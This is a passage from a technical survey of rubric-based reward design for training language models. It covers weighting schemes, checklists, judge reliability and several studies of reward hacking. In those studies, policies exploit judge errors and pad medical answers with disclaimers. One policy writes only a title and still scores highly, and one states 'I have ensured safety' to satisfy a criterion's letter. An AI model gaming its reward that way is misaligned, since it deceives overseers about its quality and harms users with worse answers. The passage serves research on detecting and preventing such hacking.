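Labels and pitfalls made little difference. Removing the labels raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfalls didn't help because models are poor at anticipating which mistakes a policy will make. The pitfalls' wording may also have contributed. The team counts an avoided pitfall as a criterion met, which works when the pitfall reads "avoids misinformation". But it told the models that wrote the rubrics to begin many pitfalls with "Does not mention". A judge that takes "Does not mention the risks" literally will credit a response for leaving the risks out.

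### What the weights decide

Weights that hardly affect an average score can still decide which of two responses the policy learns to prefer. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that allows negative weights, although all the weights in their own data were positive:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

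Here *g_k* is 1 if the judge finds that criterion *k* holds. A response earns points for meeting a criterion with a positive weight and for avoiding one with a negative weight.

For example, an article reports that a council voted 7–2 to close a library but doesn't say why. A rubric for summaries of it gives 5 points for reporting the decision, 3 for the vote count and 1 for staying under 100 words. It also lists stating a reason that isn't in the article as a pitfall with a weight of −2, and a summary that avoids the pitfall earns 2 points, so the maximum is 11. A short summary that reports the decision but omits the count scores 8. Another that includes the count but gives low use as the reason for the closure scores 9.

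| Weights | Omits the count, invents nothing | Gives the count, invents a reason |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, −2 | 8/11 = 0.73 | 9/11 = 0.82 |
| 5, 3, 1, −4 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 9/13 = 0.69 |
| Gunjal's values by label | 2.2/2.9 = 0.76 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 |

With the first set of weights, training favours the summary with the invented reason, even though the rubric forbids inventing one and the judge detected the violation. The ranking reverses once the pitfall weighs more than the vote count. The wording of the criteria is the same in every row, so the designer can fix this problem only by changing a weight.

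Teams also differ in how they handle negative weights. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the points for a pitfall and divides by the sum of the positive weights alone, which gives the two summaries 6/9 and 7/9. For any one prompt, these scores differ from those under Mahmoud's formula only by a fixed shift and scale. GRPO's normalisation removes both, so the policy gets the same update.

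### Checklists with programs attached

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a small program for any checklist item that code could verify exactly, because language model judges are poor at tasks such as counting commas.

Small models first answered each of 130,000 instructions from real conversations, with varying success. To write the checklists, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item an importance from 0 to 100. In a manual comparison on 50 instructions, checklists based on these sample answers were better overall 56% of the time, and checklists based on the instruction alone were better 38% of the time.

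The same large model rated each response on each item from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 of these ratings. If an item had a program, the team averaged the program's score, either 0 or 100, with the model's rating. A response that passes the program therefore gets at least 50 on that item, and one that fails gets at most 50, so the model's rating can narrow the gap between them but can't reverse their order.

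In early runs, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. The team responded by adding one general item, with the maximum weight, to every checklist, alongside the criteria written for each prompt. This item requires the response to address the request directly, stay on topic, and use a suitable tone.

Viswanathan and colleagues used the weighted scores to choose the better of two responses and trained with DPO. They kept only the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. Their baselines used the same kind of training with other sources of preference:

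| Source of preferences | IFEval (checkable constraints) | InFoBench (open-ended constraints) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| ArmoRM, a learned reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge giving one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows use the same judge model and nearly the same judge prompt. Training on the overall score made the policy worse on both tests, while training on the checklist made it better on both. This is strong evidence for splitting a judgment into parts. The paper's title overstates its results, though. The checklist was the only method that improved all five benchmarks, but a learned reward model called Skywork beat it by a wide margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat.

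### Ranking a whole group

GRPO compares the responses to a prompt with each other, so a judge can do the same. OpenPipe released *RULER* in July 2025 for training agents. It shows the judge several attempts at a task together, and the judge gives each one a score from 0 to 1 with an explanation. GRPO uses the scores directly as rewards. OpenPipe recommends four to eight attempts, because very large groups can confuse the judge.

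A developer using RULER does not have to write a rubric. The judge infers the goal from the agent's system prompt, so the same text guides both the agent and the judge. Developers can replace the default rubric with their own criteria, such as citing sources or avoiding emojis. OpenPipe recommends stating the goal more clearly in the system prompt if every score is low. For inconsistent rankings, its suggestions include more specific criteria and a more capable judge.

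OpenPipe gives two reasons for the design. The first is that a model can rank several attempts more easily than it can score one alone, which is also why Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons. The second is that only the rankings matter in GRPO, which isn't quite right because the gaps between scores matter too. In OpenPipe's example, the judge scores three replies to a request for a joke about computers: 0.9 for a passable joke, 0.5 for a feeble one and 0.1 for a fact about the sky. These scores give advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the judge scored the feeble joke 0.85 instead, the ranking would be the same, but the advantages would be +0.77, +0.64 and −1.41, and training would make feeble jokes more likely.

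According to OpenPipe, models trained with RULER slightly outperformed models trained with hand-crafted rewards on three of four tasks, and the method can make implementation two to three times faster. If so, a general judge prompt can replace task-specific reward code. But OpenPipe is evaluating its own product, and small margins on four tasks aren't enough to establish this. OpenPipe also explains how to add hand-coded rewards to the judge's scores, though it says this is usually unnecessary.

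### What developers use

DeepSeek used learned reward models to train R1 on general tasks, but stopped using them for hard-to-verify tasks in a later model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rubric-guided training data and a generative reward model, which is a judge trained to reason in text before giving a score. Unlike a learned reward model, a generative one can take a new rubric as input and apply it.

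DeepSeek-V4 uses the same network as policy and judge. DeepSeek trains it with reinforcement learning to answer and to judge, so that better reasoning improves both. The company says this makes scoring highly robust with only a small set of human annotations. Those annotations matter more than their number suggests, because a model that judges itself may miss the same mistakes it makes when answering.

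The system still relies heavily on code. DeepSeek says it typically uses simple rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. It also trains the model at three levels of reasoning effort, with a different length penalty for each. The rewards train separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. A final model then generates text and learns to match the probabilities that more than ten specialists assign to it. This replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, so DeepSeek no longer has to balance different rewards within one run, though it still sets a weight for each specialist.

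*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes its rewards in much more detail. Thomson Reuters built the Thomson models for legal, tax and news work, starting from open Qwen models. It trained them with GSPO, which calculates advantages the same way as GRPO but applies clipping to whole responses instead of single tokens. About two thirds of the roughly 25 rewards come from judges, and the rest from programs.

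| Model | Coded | Learned | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Answer matching, tests, format, language | Reward models for helpfulness and safety | Comparison prompt and safety guidelines |
| DeepSeek-V4 | Length penalties, with rules and tests typical for easily verified tasks | A judge that improves through reinforcement learning | Rubrics |
| Thomson | Exact answers, citations, tool calls, formulas for combining scores | No separate reward model in the library | Expert rubrics, fixed criteria, rules based on a constitution |

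In Thomson, professionals wrote questions in their own fields and refined the rubrics. For reasoning, drafting and transactional work, the judge scores four to six criteria on a scale of 1 to 7. Shan and Shao note that yes-or-no checklists are easy to add up but coarse, and that scales with several described levels are a compromise.

Chen and colleagues combine these scores with a geometric mean. A contract clause that scores 7, 7, 7 and 1 has a higher ordinary average than a clause with four 5s (5.5 against 5), but a lower geometric mean (4.3 against 5). Good prose therefore can't make up for a draft that makes no commercial sense. Some failures, such as writing the wrong type of document, set the whole reward to zero. A similar rule would have dealt with the dangerous dose of bicarbonate.

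These rubrics assess the quality of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues leave factual correctness to other rewards, because a judge without access to the documents can't verify it reliably. For factuality, one judge splits a report into separate claims, and another compares each claim with the sources cited in the same paragraph. A supported claim gets 1 point, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1, one with irrelevant sources 0.05 and a contradicted one 0. The reward is the average score, so a report with seven supported claims, two uncited and one contradicted gets 7.2/10 = 0.72. A report with a single supported claim would get full marks, but a separate reward for completeness discourages such reports.

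Programs score the citations. One looks up each cited authority in a database and rewards the share that exist. Another discourages repetition by dividing the number of different sources by the sum of √*n*, where *n* is how often the report cites each source. A report with only one source scores 0.71 if it cites that source twice and 0.33 if it cites it nine times. A designer chose the square root to set how much repetition to tolerate, much as designers chose the weights in the robot rewards of the 1990s and 2010s.

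The Thomson team also turned general principles into specific rules. Experts listed contested issues in more than 100 countries, and software generated rules for each issue from a constitution. For example, under the rules for Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the model must not refuse merely because the subject is sensitive, and must not use inflammatory words such as "barbaric". The team reviewed some of the rules by hand, then generated questions designed to provoke violations.

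The larger Thomson model averaged 78.5% across the team's benchmarks, compared with 73.0% for the Qwen model it started from. The improvement also reflects new training data and two rounds of DPO, so it is weak evidence of the effect of the rewards alone.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

A judge may give the same response different scores on different occasions. GRPO's normalisation can enlarge these accidental differences. Chen and colleagues therefore test each judge before training. They have it score the same responses several times and compare two quantities: the variance of single scores across responses to the same prompt, σ²_group, and the variance when the judge scores an unchanged response again, σ²_judge. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

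$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{group}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}} - 1$$

If the variances are 0.05 and 0.02, the squared ratio is 1.5, so real differences between responses contribute 1.5 times as much variance as the judge's inconsistency. If the judge scored responses at random, the two variances would be equal on average and the ratio would be zero.

Experts can't review every change to a prompt, so the team uses this test to reject combinations of judge model, prompt, reasoning effort and number of criteria per call. The team found that the ratio usually indicated whether a reward would rise during training. But a judge can be consistent and wrong, so the team still compares the judge's scores with expert opinion.

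In RAR², Yin and colleagues at Tencent and several universities apply a similar idea to single criteria during training. The judge gives five verdicts on every criterion for each of 16 responses. Suppose the criterion is whether a response explains a diagnosis clearly. If all five verdicts are yes for one response and no for another, the criterion separates them. If three are yes for one and two for the other, the difference is probably noise, although a single verdict on each might have looked just as decisive.

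Let φ be the correlation between repeated verdicts on the same response. The share of the variation in the average of *K* verdicts that reflects stable differences between responses is

$$\rho_K = \frac{K\varphi}{1+(K-1)\varphi}$$

This share reaches one half at a φ of 0.5 with one verdict, but at a φ of 0.17 with five. RAR² estimates the probability that the share is at least one half, and drops the criterion for that prompt if the probability is too low. It keeps criteria when the evidence is insufficient, and developers can protect others from removal. For example, a criterion that requires a warning to seek urgent care might be hard to judge consistently but too important to drop.

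More than 40% of the criteria that Yin and colleagues measured during training on HealthBench were unstable. Dropping the unreliable ones raised the average score over five test sets from 30.6% to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The baseline, the explicit method of *Rubrics as Rewards*, averaged the same number of verdicts, so repeated judging alone can't explain the gain. Their method, RAR², also beat POW3R, an earlier method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ. Those differences may come from the judge, so giving them more weight can also amplify noise.

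Making the judge deterministic, by having it always choose its most probable next token, made its verdicts more stable. But its agreement with experts was more than 15% lower than when the same judge reasoned at length, so much of the extra consistency came from repeating the same mistakes.

### Learning what each criterion reveals

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the designer's weights altogether. They borrow a method from educational testing, where questions differ in how hard they are and in how well they separate strong students from weak ones. In their version, called Rubric Response Theory, each criterion has a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, and a response of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability

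$$P(\text{met}) = \Phi\big(a(z-b)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. A small network predicts *a* and *b* from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and keeps learning from the judge's verdicts during training. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts on a response, given a prior assumption that most responses are near the average.

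Suppose a rubric has three equally weighted criteria with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, each with a discrimination of 1. If two responses each meet two criteria, a weighted sum scores both 0.67. With a standard normal prior, the response that fails only the hardest criterion gets an estimated quality of 0.34, and the one that fails only the easiest gets 0.25. A good response is less likely to fail an easy criterion than a hard one, so failing the easy one lowers the estimate more.

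The benefit for the trained policy varied across models. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share of criteria met was 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary weighted sums, averaged over four datasets. The share was 0.2 points lower with a smaller Qwen model and 0.1 points higher with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each figure comes from one training run per condition.

The savings in judging may be more useful. Depending on the dataset and policy, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every response in a group, so they did not affect the comparison under a weighted sum. The method can choose which criteria to judge next based on how much each is likely to reveal about the current responses. When the judge assessed only half the criteria, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained with weighted sums on the full rubric. Judging takes longer than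 any other stage, and partial judging made each training step 24% to 29% faster on the medical and science datasets.

The calculation assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. Yazdani and colleagues acknowledge that rubrics with explicit trade-offs may need several qualities, as when adding detail makes a summary more complete but less concise. Their reward also ignores the points a designer assigns to each criterion, because it measures how much a verdict reveals about quality, not how much the criterion should matter. A designer who considers an invented fact the worst fault in a summary can no longer give it a larger weight.

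## What happens when a policy is trained against written criteria, 2025 to 2026

A rubric reward consists mostly of text, so designing one looks a lot like writing a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) takes this close to its limit. The designer writes questions about a response, such as "Is the answer correct?", and one or more evaluator models give the probability of the desired reply to each question. The reward is

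$$r(x,y) = \sum_j v_j \sum_k w_k \log p_{j,k}$$

where $p_{j,k}$ is the probability that evaluator *j* assigns to the desired reply to question *k*. If an evaluator's probability of "yes" rises from 50% to 90%, the logarithm rises from −0.69 to −0.11. A designer who wants different behaviour can simply ask a different question. The only numbers left to choose are the weights *v* and *w*, which an expert still sets by hand.

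The wording of a rubric also affects a judge model, much as the wording of a prompt affects a chatbot. In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) treat one judge with two rubrics as two different measuring instruments. In their example, a judge whose rubric asks for helpful, factual and clear answers gives a high score to a fluent reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop allows 30 days. To test a criterion, they had one model write responses meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. Another model, which saw neither the strategy nor the score, decided which high-scoring responses actually violated it. Editing the criteria, for example by capping the score or listing things not to reward, cut the success rate of these attacks from 46.4% to 36.0%.

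Writing criteria for a judge model is less like prompt engineering once training starts. A user's prompt goes to a model trained to follow instructions, while a judge prompt goes to a model that scores another model's responses. After hundreds or thousands of updates, the judge is scoring text that training has selected for high scores. The policy usually receives a single number, which doesn't show which criterion it failed.

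Mahmoud and colleagues used the same rubrics first in prompts and then as a reward. When they put each question's rubric in the prompt of an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, its medical answers earned 75% of the available points, compared with 25% without the rubric. They then used the rubrics as a reward, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The trained policy, answering without the rubric, never scored above 38%. For science questions, the scores were 65% with the rubric in the prompt, 30% without it and at most 36% after training.

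The comparison between putting the rubric in the prompt and training against it favours the prompt, because these rubrics contain much of the answer. One criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which gives the model the exact fact to include. Real users don't supply such a list. Still, a small model could follow most of the criteria when they were in its prompt, so unclear wording can't explain most of the shortfall after training.

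### Errors in applying the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. For each field, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive model, and kept everything else the same. To check the judges, they had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 apply the same rubrics to the same responses. They did not use the panel's verdicts in training.

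Every 25 training steps, the team looked for criteria that the judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous check. These show what training has just taught the policy to do. The exploitation rate is the share of that new credit which all three panel models reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

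If the newly credited criteria have a total weight of 20, and the panel unanimously rejects some with a combined weight of 13, the rate is 65%. This estimate is cautious because a criterion counts as rejected only when all three models reject it.

| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
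| Exploitation rate, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, about two thirds of the judge's new credit was for criteria that the panel found the response hadn't met. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. Testing the judge on the untrained model's responses had given little warning of this, since only 10.3% of its medical verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters got better scores from the panel, but their exploitation rates rose by about as much.

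HealthBench scores, assigned by a different model, followed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weaker judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the stronger judge scored 0.316 at step 450.

The team collected 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each error. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge gave credit though the response met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge credited something the response did not state, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a related idea, or any mention of the topic, in place of the specific claim.

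In the most common type of error, 32.9% of the total, the judge overlooked one of the conditions in a criterion. This happened even though the grading prompt included an instruction to consider every part of a criterion and return "true" only if the response met them all. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many errors as GPT-4o-mini, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. Rewording the instruction is therefore unlikely to help much, though writing criteria that each contain a single requirement might.

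The panel is also an imperfect reference. On a separate set of medical responses graded by experts, the panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9 on macro-F1, which measures agreement with equal weight on passes and failures. The stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel models did, some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. The team also did only one training run per condition.

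A developer can't usually afford three frontier models at every check, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose a stopping signal that needs no judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric *C* in its prompt, then calculates how probable the same responses are without it. The average difference per token is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{|y|}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, C)\big]$$

Δ approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. In all four runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weaker judge, the training reward was still rising near the end of the run, so it never indicated that training should stop.

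### Errors in the rubric itself

A better judge can't make up for a rubric that omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the final medical policy trained under the stronger judge, using 500 prompts. A panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when judging without them.

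These are the average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims. This run counts as reward hacking even though the judge mostly applied the rubric correctly.

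However, the name "rubric-free" is slightly misleading, because the judges still had written criteria: the dimensions in the table. The judges were also instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness, and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. The second instruction describes the trained policy's weakness rather well, and without it the majority for the original model might have been smaller.

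Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or formatting. Only 8.6% rewards avoiding faults, including false statements. They suggest that this imbalance is natural, because a writer can list what a good answer should mention but not every way an answer might be misleading, bloated or subtly wrong. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer.

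The team presents this as a plausible mechanism, supported by correlations. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more presence criteria also wrote longer answers (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting the other criteria had no relation to length. The HealthBench results are a further hint. Physicians put 22.5% of that rubric weight on avoiding faults, and when the team repeated the comparison on HealthBench prompts, the trained policy's overall rating fell by 0.24 points rather than 1.02. But the prompts differ as well as the rubrics. The team didn't retrain with a rebalanced rubric, so the study can't establish that the imbalance caused the decline.

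### Adding up the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3 policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It kept the wording of the criteria fixed and varied how verdicts on those criteria were converted into a numerical reward.

The study scores medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria specific to each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training the smaller model on a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one case, the policy did not mention calling 911 until 2,165 characters into its answer. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy produced more than 10,000 characters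 and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The incentive was already visible when the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward, a weighted sum, changed. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about the same size of change as a harmless paraphrase caused. Recommending a risky, unnecessary test changed it by only 0.3. A policy would therefore receive a higher reward if it left out the most important recommendation but named one more relevant item.

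Under a weighted sum, a criterion pays the same whether or not the rest of the answer makes sense. The alternative is to put criteria into groups that correspond to stages of care, such as ruling out emergencies, and to pay for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. If the criteria are independent, and the answer meets criterion *i* with probability $p_i$, the value of improving on that criterion becomes

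$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_\ell W_\ell} \prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

where $W_k$ is the weight of the group and the product covers the other criteria in it. Take a group of three equally weighted criteria that carries a quarter of the total weight. Under a sum, raising one probability by 0.1 always adds 0.008 to the expected reward. With grouping, it adds 0.020 if the policy meets each of the others 90% of the time, but only 0.0025 if it meets them 20% and 50% of the time. The policy gains more by finishing a stage than by collecting easy points from stages it will fail anyway.

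The researchers also had a model rewrite each group as a single description with a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the group's credit. They call this version ProRubric. These are the medical results for the smaller model, averaged over three runs:

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
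| Weighted sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Lowering the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. A strong KL penalty restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the original model. Changing how the verdicts were combined made the largest difference. Having the judge give the whole checklist one score worked as well as using the specially rewritten groups of criteria. Gunjal and colleagues had also got their best results with a single score.

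But no version of the reward restored appropriateness to its starting level. Grouping recovered about a third of the loss. The groups' scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one stage by writing more about another. The paper presents its result as an alternative to Mahmoud's explanation, but the two are compatible, because a sum rewards easy additions and, without penalties, the harm they do doesn't lower the score. A model trained to imitate good answers to the same kind of prompts scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above any policy trained on a rubric reward, with a coverage of about 35. But imitation lowered its score on a medical exam by 5.7 points.

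The damage also depended on the field. Training on a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judges comparing answers without a rubric disagreed about whether training had made the science answers worse. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's science answers 90.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them only 1.2% of the time. In medicine, both usually preferred the untrained model's answers, GPT-5.6-luna 93.6% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65.7%.

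### The same words applied to different responses

Written criteria can be interpreted in different ways even before training begins. Shan and Shao distinguish two problems, ambiguity and underspecification. A term like "helpfulness" is ambiguous because its meaning depends on the user, while a criterion is underspecified if it specifies what to evaluate but not how. They cite work in which judges given a description of each score level still agreed only moderately with people. Kendall's τ was 0.3 to 0.4, which means they ranked 65% to 70% of pairs in the same order, if there are no ties.

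Shan and Shao also argue that the meaning of a criterion can shift during training while its text stays the same, which they call semantic drift. One cause is that the responses change. An example is the instruction that a summary should make only claims the article supports. Early in training, some summaries of the library story invent a reason for the closure, and almost any judge will mark them down. Once the policy has stopped inventing reasons, the remaining differences may come down to borderline additions such as "Lyon, in France". How the judge tends to score such additions barely affected the reward at first but now determines it, and GRPO magnifies the differences.

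The policy can also learn to satisfy the letter of a criterion, for example by stating "I have ensured safety". And where developers keep training the judge, the scoring itself changes. Shan and Shao propose measuring drift by having the judge score a fixed set of responses at the start and again at training step *t*, and taking one minus the correlation between the two sets of scores:

$$\text{Drift}(c, t) = 1 - \mathrm{corr}\big(s_t(c,x,y),\; s_0(c,x,y)\big)$$

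This measure would detect a change in the judge. But a frozen judge scores the same responses the same way, apart from random variation, so the measure stays near zero however much the policy has learned to exploit the criterion. Detecting that exploitation requires fresh responses and an independent check, as in Mahmoud's exploitation rate. In that study, the judge misapplied the rubrics more often as training went on, but the mix of errors hardly changed.

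Shan and Shao treat four points as established: scores depend on the wording of the prompt, judges need calibration, the granularity of the criteria matters, and optimising too hard against an imperfect measure does harm. They describe semantic drift and the exploitation of gaps in wording as their own synthesis of the literature. They leave as open hypotheses that scoring under several versions of a rubric would be more robust, and that vague criteria are useful because they leave room for refinement.

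### Do better judgments make better rewards?

If judge errors cause part of the problem, developers need a way to choose a judge. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the obvious test, agreement with experts or with a stronger model on a fixed set of responses, is an unreliable guide to how well a judge will train a policy. They varied how a judge reported its verdicts on medical and scientific rubrics, trained two small policies with each version, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

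Policies trained with a judge that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 scored higher than those trained with true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though that judge's verdicts were less accurate with ratings in every setting tested. This is probably because GRPO uses only the score differences between responses in the same group. If six of eight responses score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied. Ratings produced fewer ties in every setting, so more responses affected the update.

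Judges often write an explanation before each verdict. In these experiments, giving the verdict before the explanation produced the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's explanation can lead it to the wrong verdict. Scoring all the criteria in one call used less compute but gave a higher score in only six of 16 comparisons. It also made the smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria near the start and middle of the list. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs, so the counts are better evidence than any single result.

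These changes concern the format of the judge's output, not the criteria, so a designer who thinks only about the wording of the rubric could easily overlook them.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about static tests in a larger study of reasoning judges, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold" judge in place of people, much as Gao and colleagues had used a large reward model. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some gave the score immediately, while others reasoned first. After fine-tuning, the two types agreed with the gold judge about equally well on a fixed test set.

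Policies trained with the immediate judges, including one with 14 billion parameters, soon earned rising rewards from the training judge but falling scores from the gold judge. Policies trained with a reasoning judge of only 4 billion parameters kept improving by the gold judge's standard. Giving the immediate judges rubrics written by the gold judge didn't close the gap. Reasoning judges can still be misled, and the team needed as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the policy.

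*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found nearly the opposite. In most of its comparisons, judges that gave only an answer trained better policies than judges that reasoned first. The difference may come from how the reasoning judges were trained. The newer study trained them with GRPO, and Liu and colleagues had found that GRPO alone wasn't enough and that a reasoning judge also had to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. The newer study's best policies could also be repetitive, and in one setting with an answer-only judge, 94% of the responses shared the same opening line.

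*EvoRS* (2026) concludes from results like these that developers should test a judge on text from the training run as well as on a fixed benchmark.

### Revising the text during training

A developer who finds a loophole can add a sentence to the judge prompt and retrain the policy. For an essay-writing task, one team did this by hand over more than 60 training runs, watching for tricks and adjusting the criteria to fit human scores. Each trial required training a policy, whereas someone improving an ordinary prompt can see the effect of a new sentence in seconds.

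Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Evaluative Thinking*, automated the revisions within a single training run. Their method, Meta Policy Optimization, adds a model that supervises the judge. At regular intervals, this model reads a sample of the task prompts, the policy's responses, the current judge prompt and the scores. It looks for loopholes and gaps, proposes changes for each sample, and merges them into a new judge prompt. In the essay experiment, it revised the judge prompt 40 times while a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on about 26,000 prompts.

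GPT-4o then compared essays from the different policies, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column:

| Judge prompt | 32-billion-parameter judge | 72-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 794 | 889 |
| Simple prompt, fixed | 984 | 1111 |
| Prompt refined with GPT-4o, then fixed | 970 | 1050 |
| Expert's prompt, fixed | 1084 | 706 |
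| Simple prompt, revised during training | 1168 | 1244 |

The expert's prompt was the best fixed prompt with the smaller judge, but training with the larger judge failed. In the failed run, the policy often wrote only a title, such as "Robots and the Future of Humanity: A Dilemma of Progress and Responsibility", and still received 4 or 5 points out of 5. Two repeat runs also failed. A prompt that specifies the reward well with one judge can therefore be useless with another, even a larger one.

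Policies trained with revised prompts also at times wrote only titles or answered in Chinese, but later revisions stopped this. The revised prompts outperformed the prompt that had taken more than 60 runs to write. With the larger judge, the policy trained with revisions was rated 1064 and the other 1003, so GPT-4o would prefer the first about 59% of the time. Most of the useful changes came in the first five to ten revisions.

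The method has been tested on only one small policy, and no humans rated the essays. The gain was smaller on mathematics, where accuracy was 50.4% with revisions and 48.8% with the fixed simple prompt. On summaries of legislation, GPT-4o preferred the policy trained on the prompt that GPT-4o had helped refine, while the policy trained with revisions had better ROUGE scores. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favours responses that follow its own criteria, but they haven't tested this. Revising the prompt also makes the reward a less reliable measure of progress. The same essays scored lower under later, stricter prompts, so a policy could improve while its reward stayed flat.

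Other methods update the model that writes the rubrics. In *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, a rubric generator trains alongside the policy. It earns a reward of 1 if its criteria lead a small frozen judge to rank a pair of the policy's responses correctly, and 0 otherwise. With good enough criteria, a judge with only 0.6 billion parameters can provide a useful signal. Shan and Shao report that an early criterion in this system was "Ensure mathematical accuracy", while a later one specified that the answer is 144, derived from a perimeter of 48. The rubric had become an answer key, which is hard to misapply and which a program could largely check, but which no longer contains a general principle.

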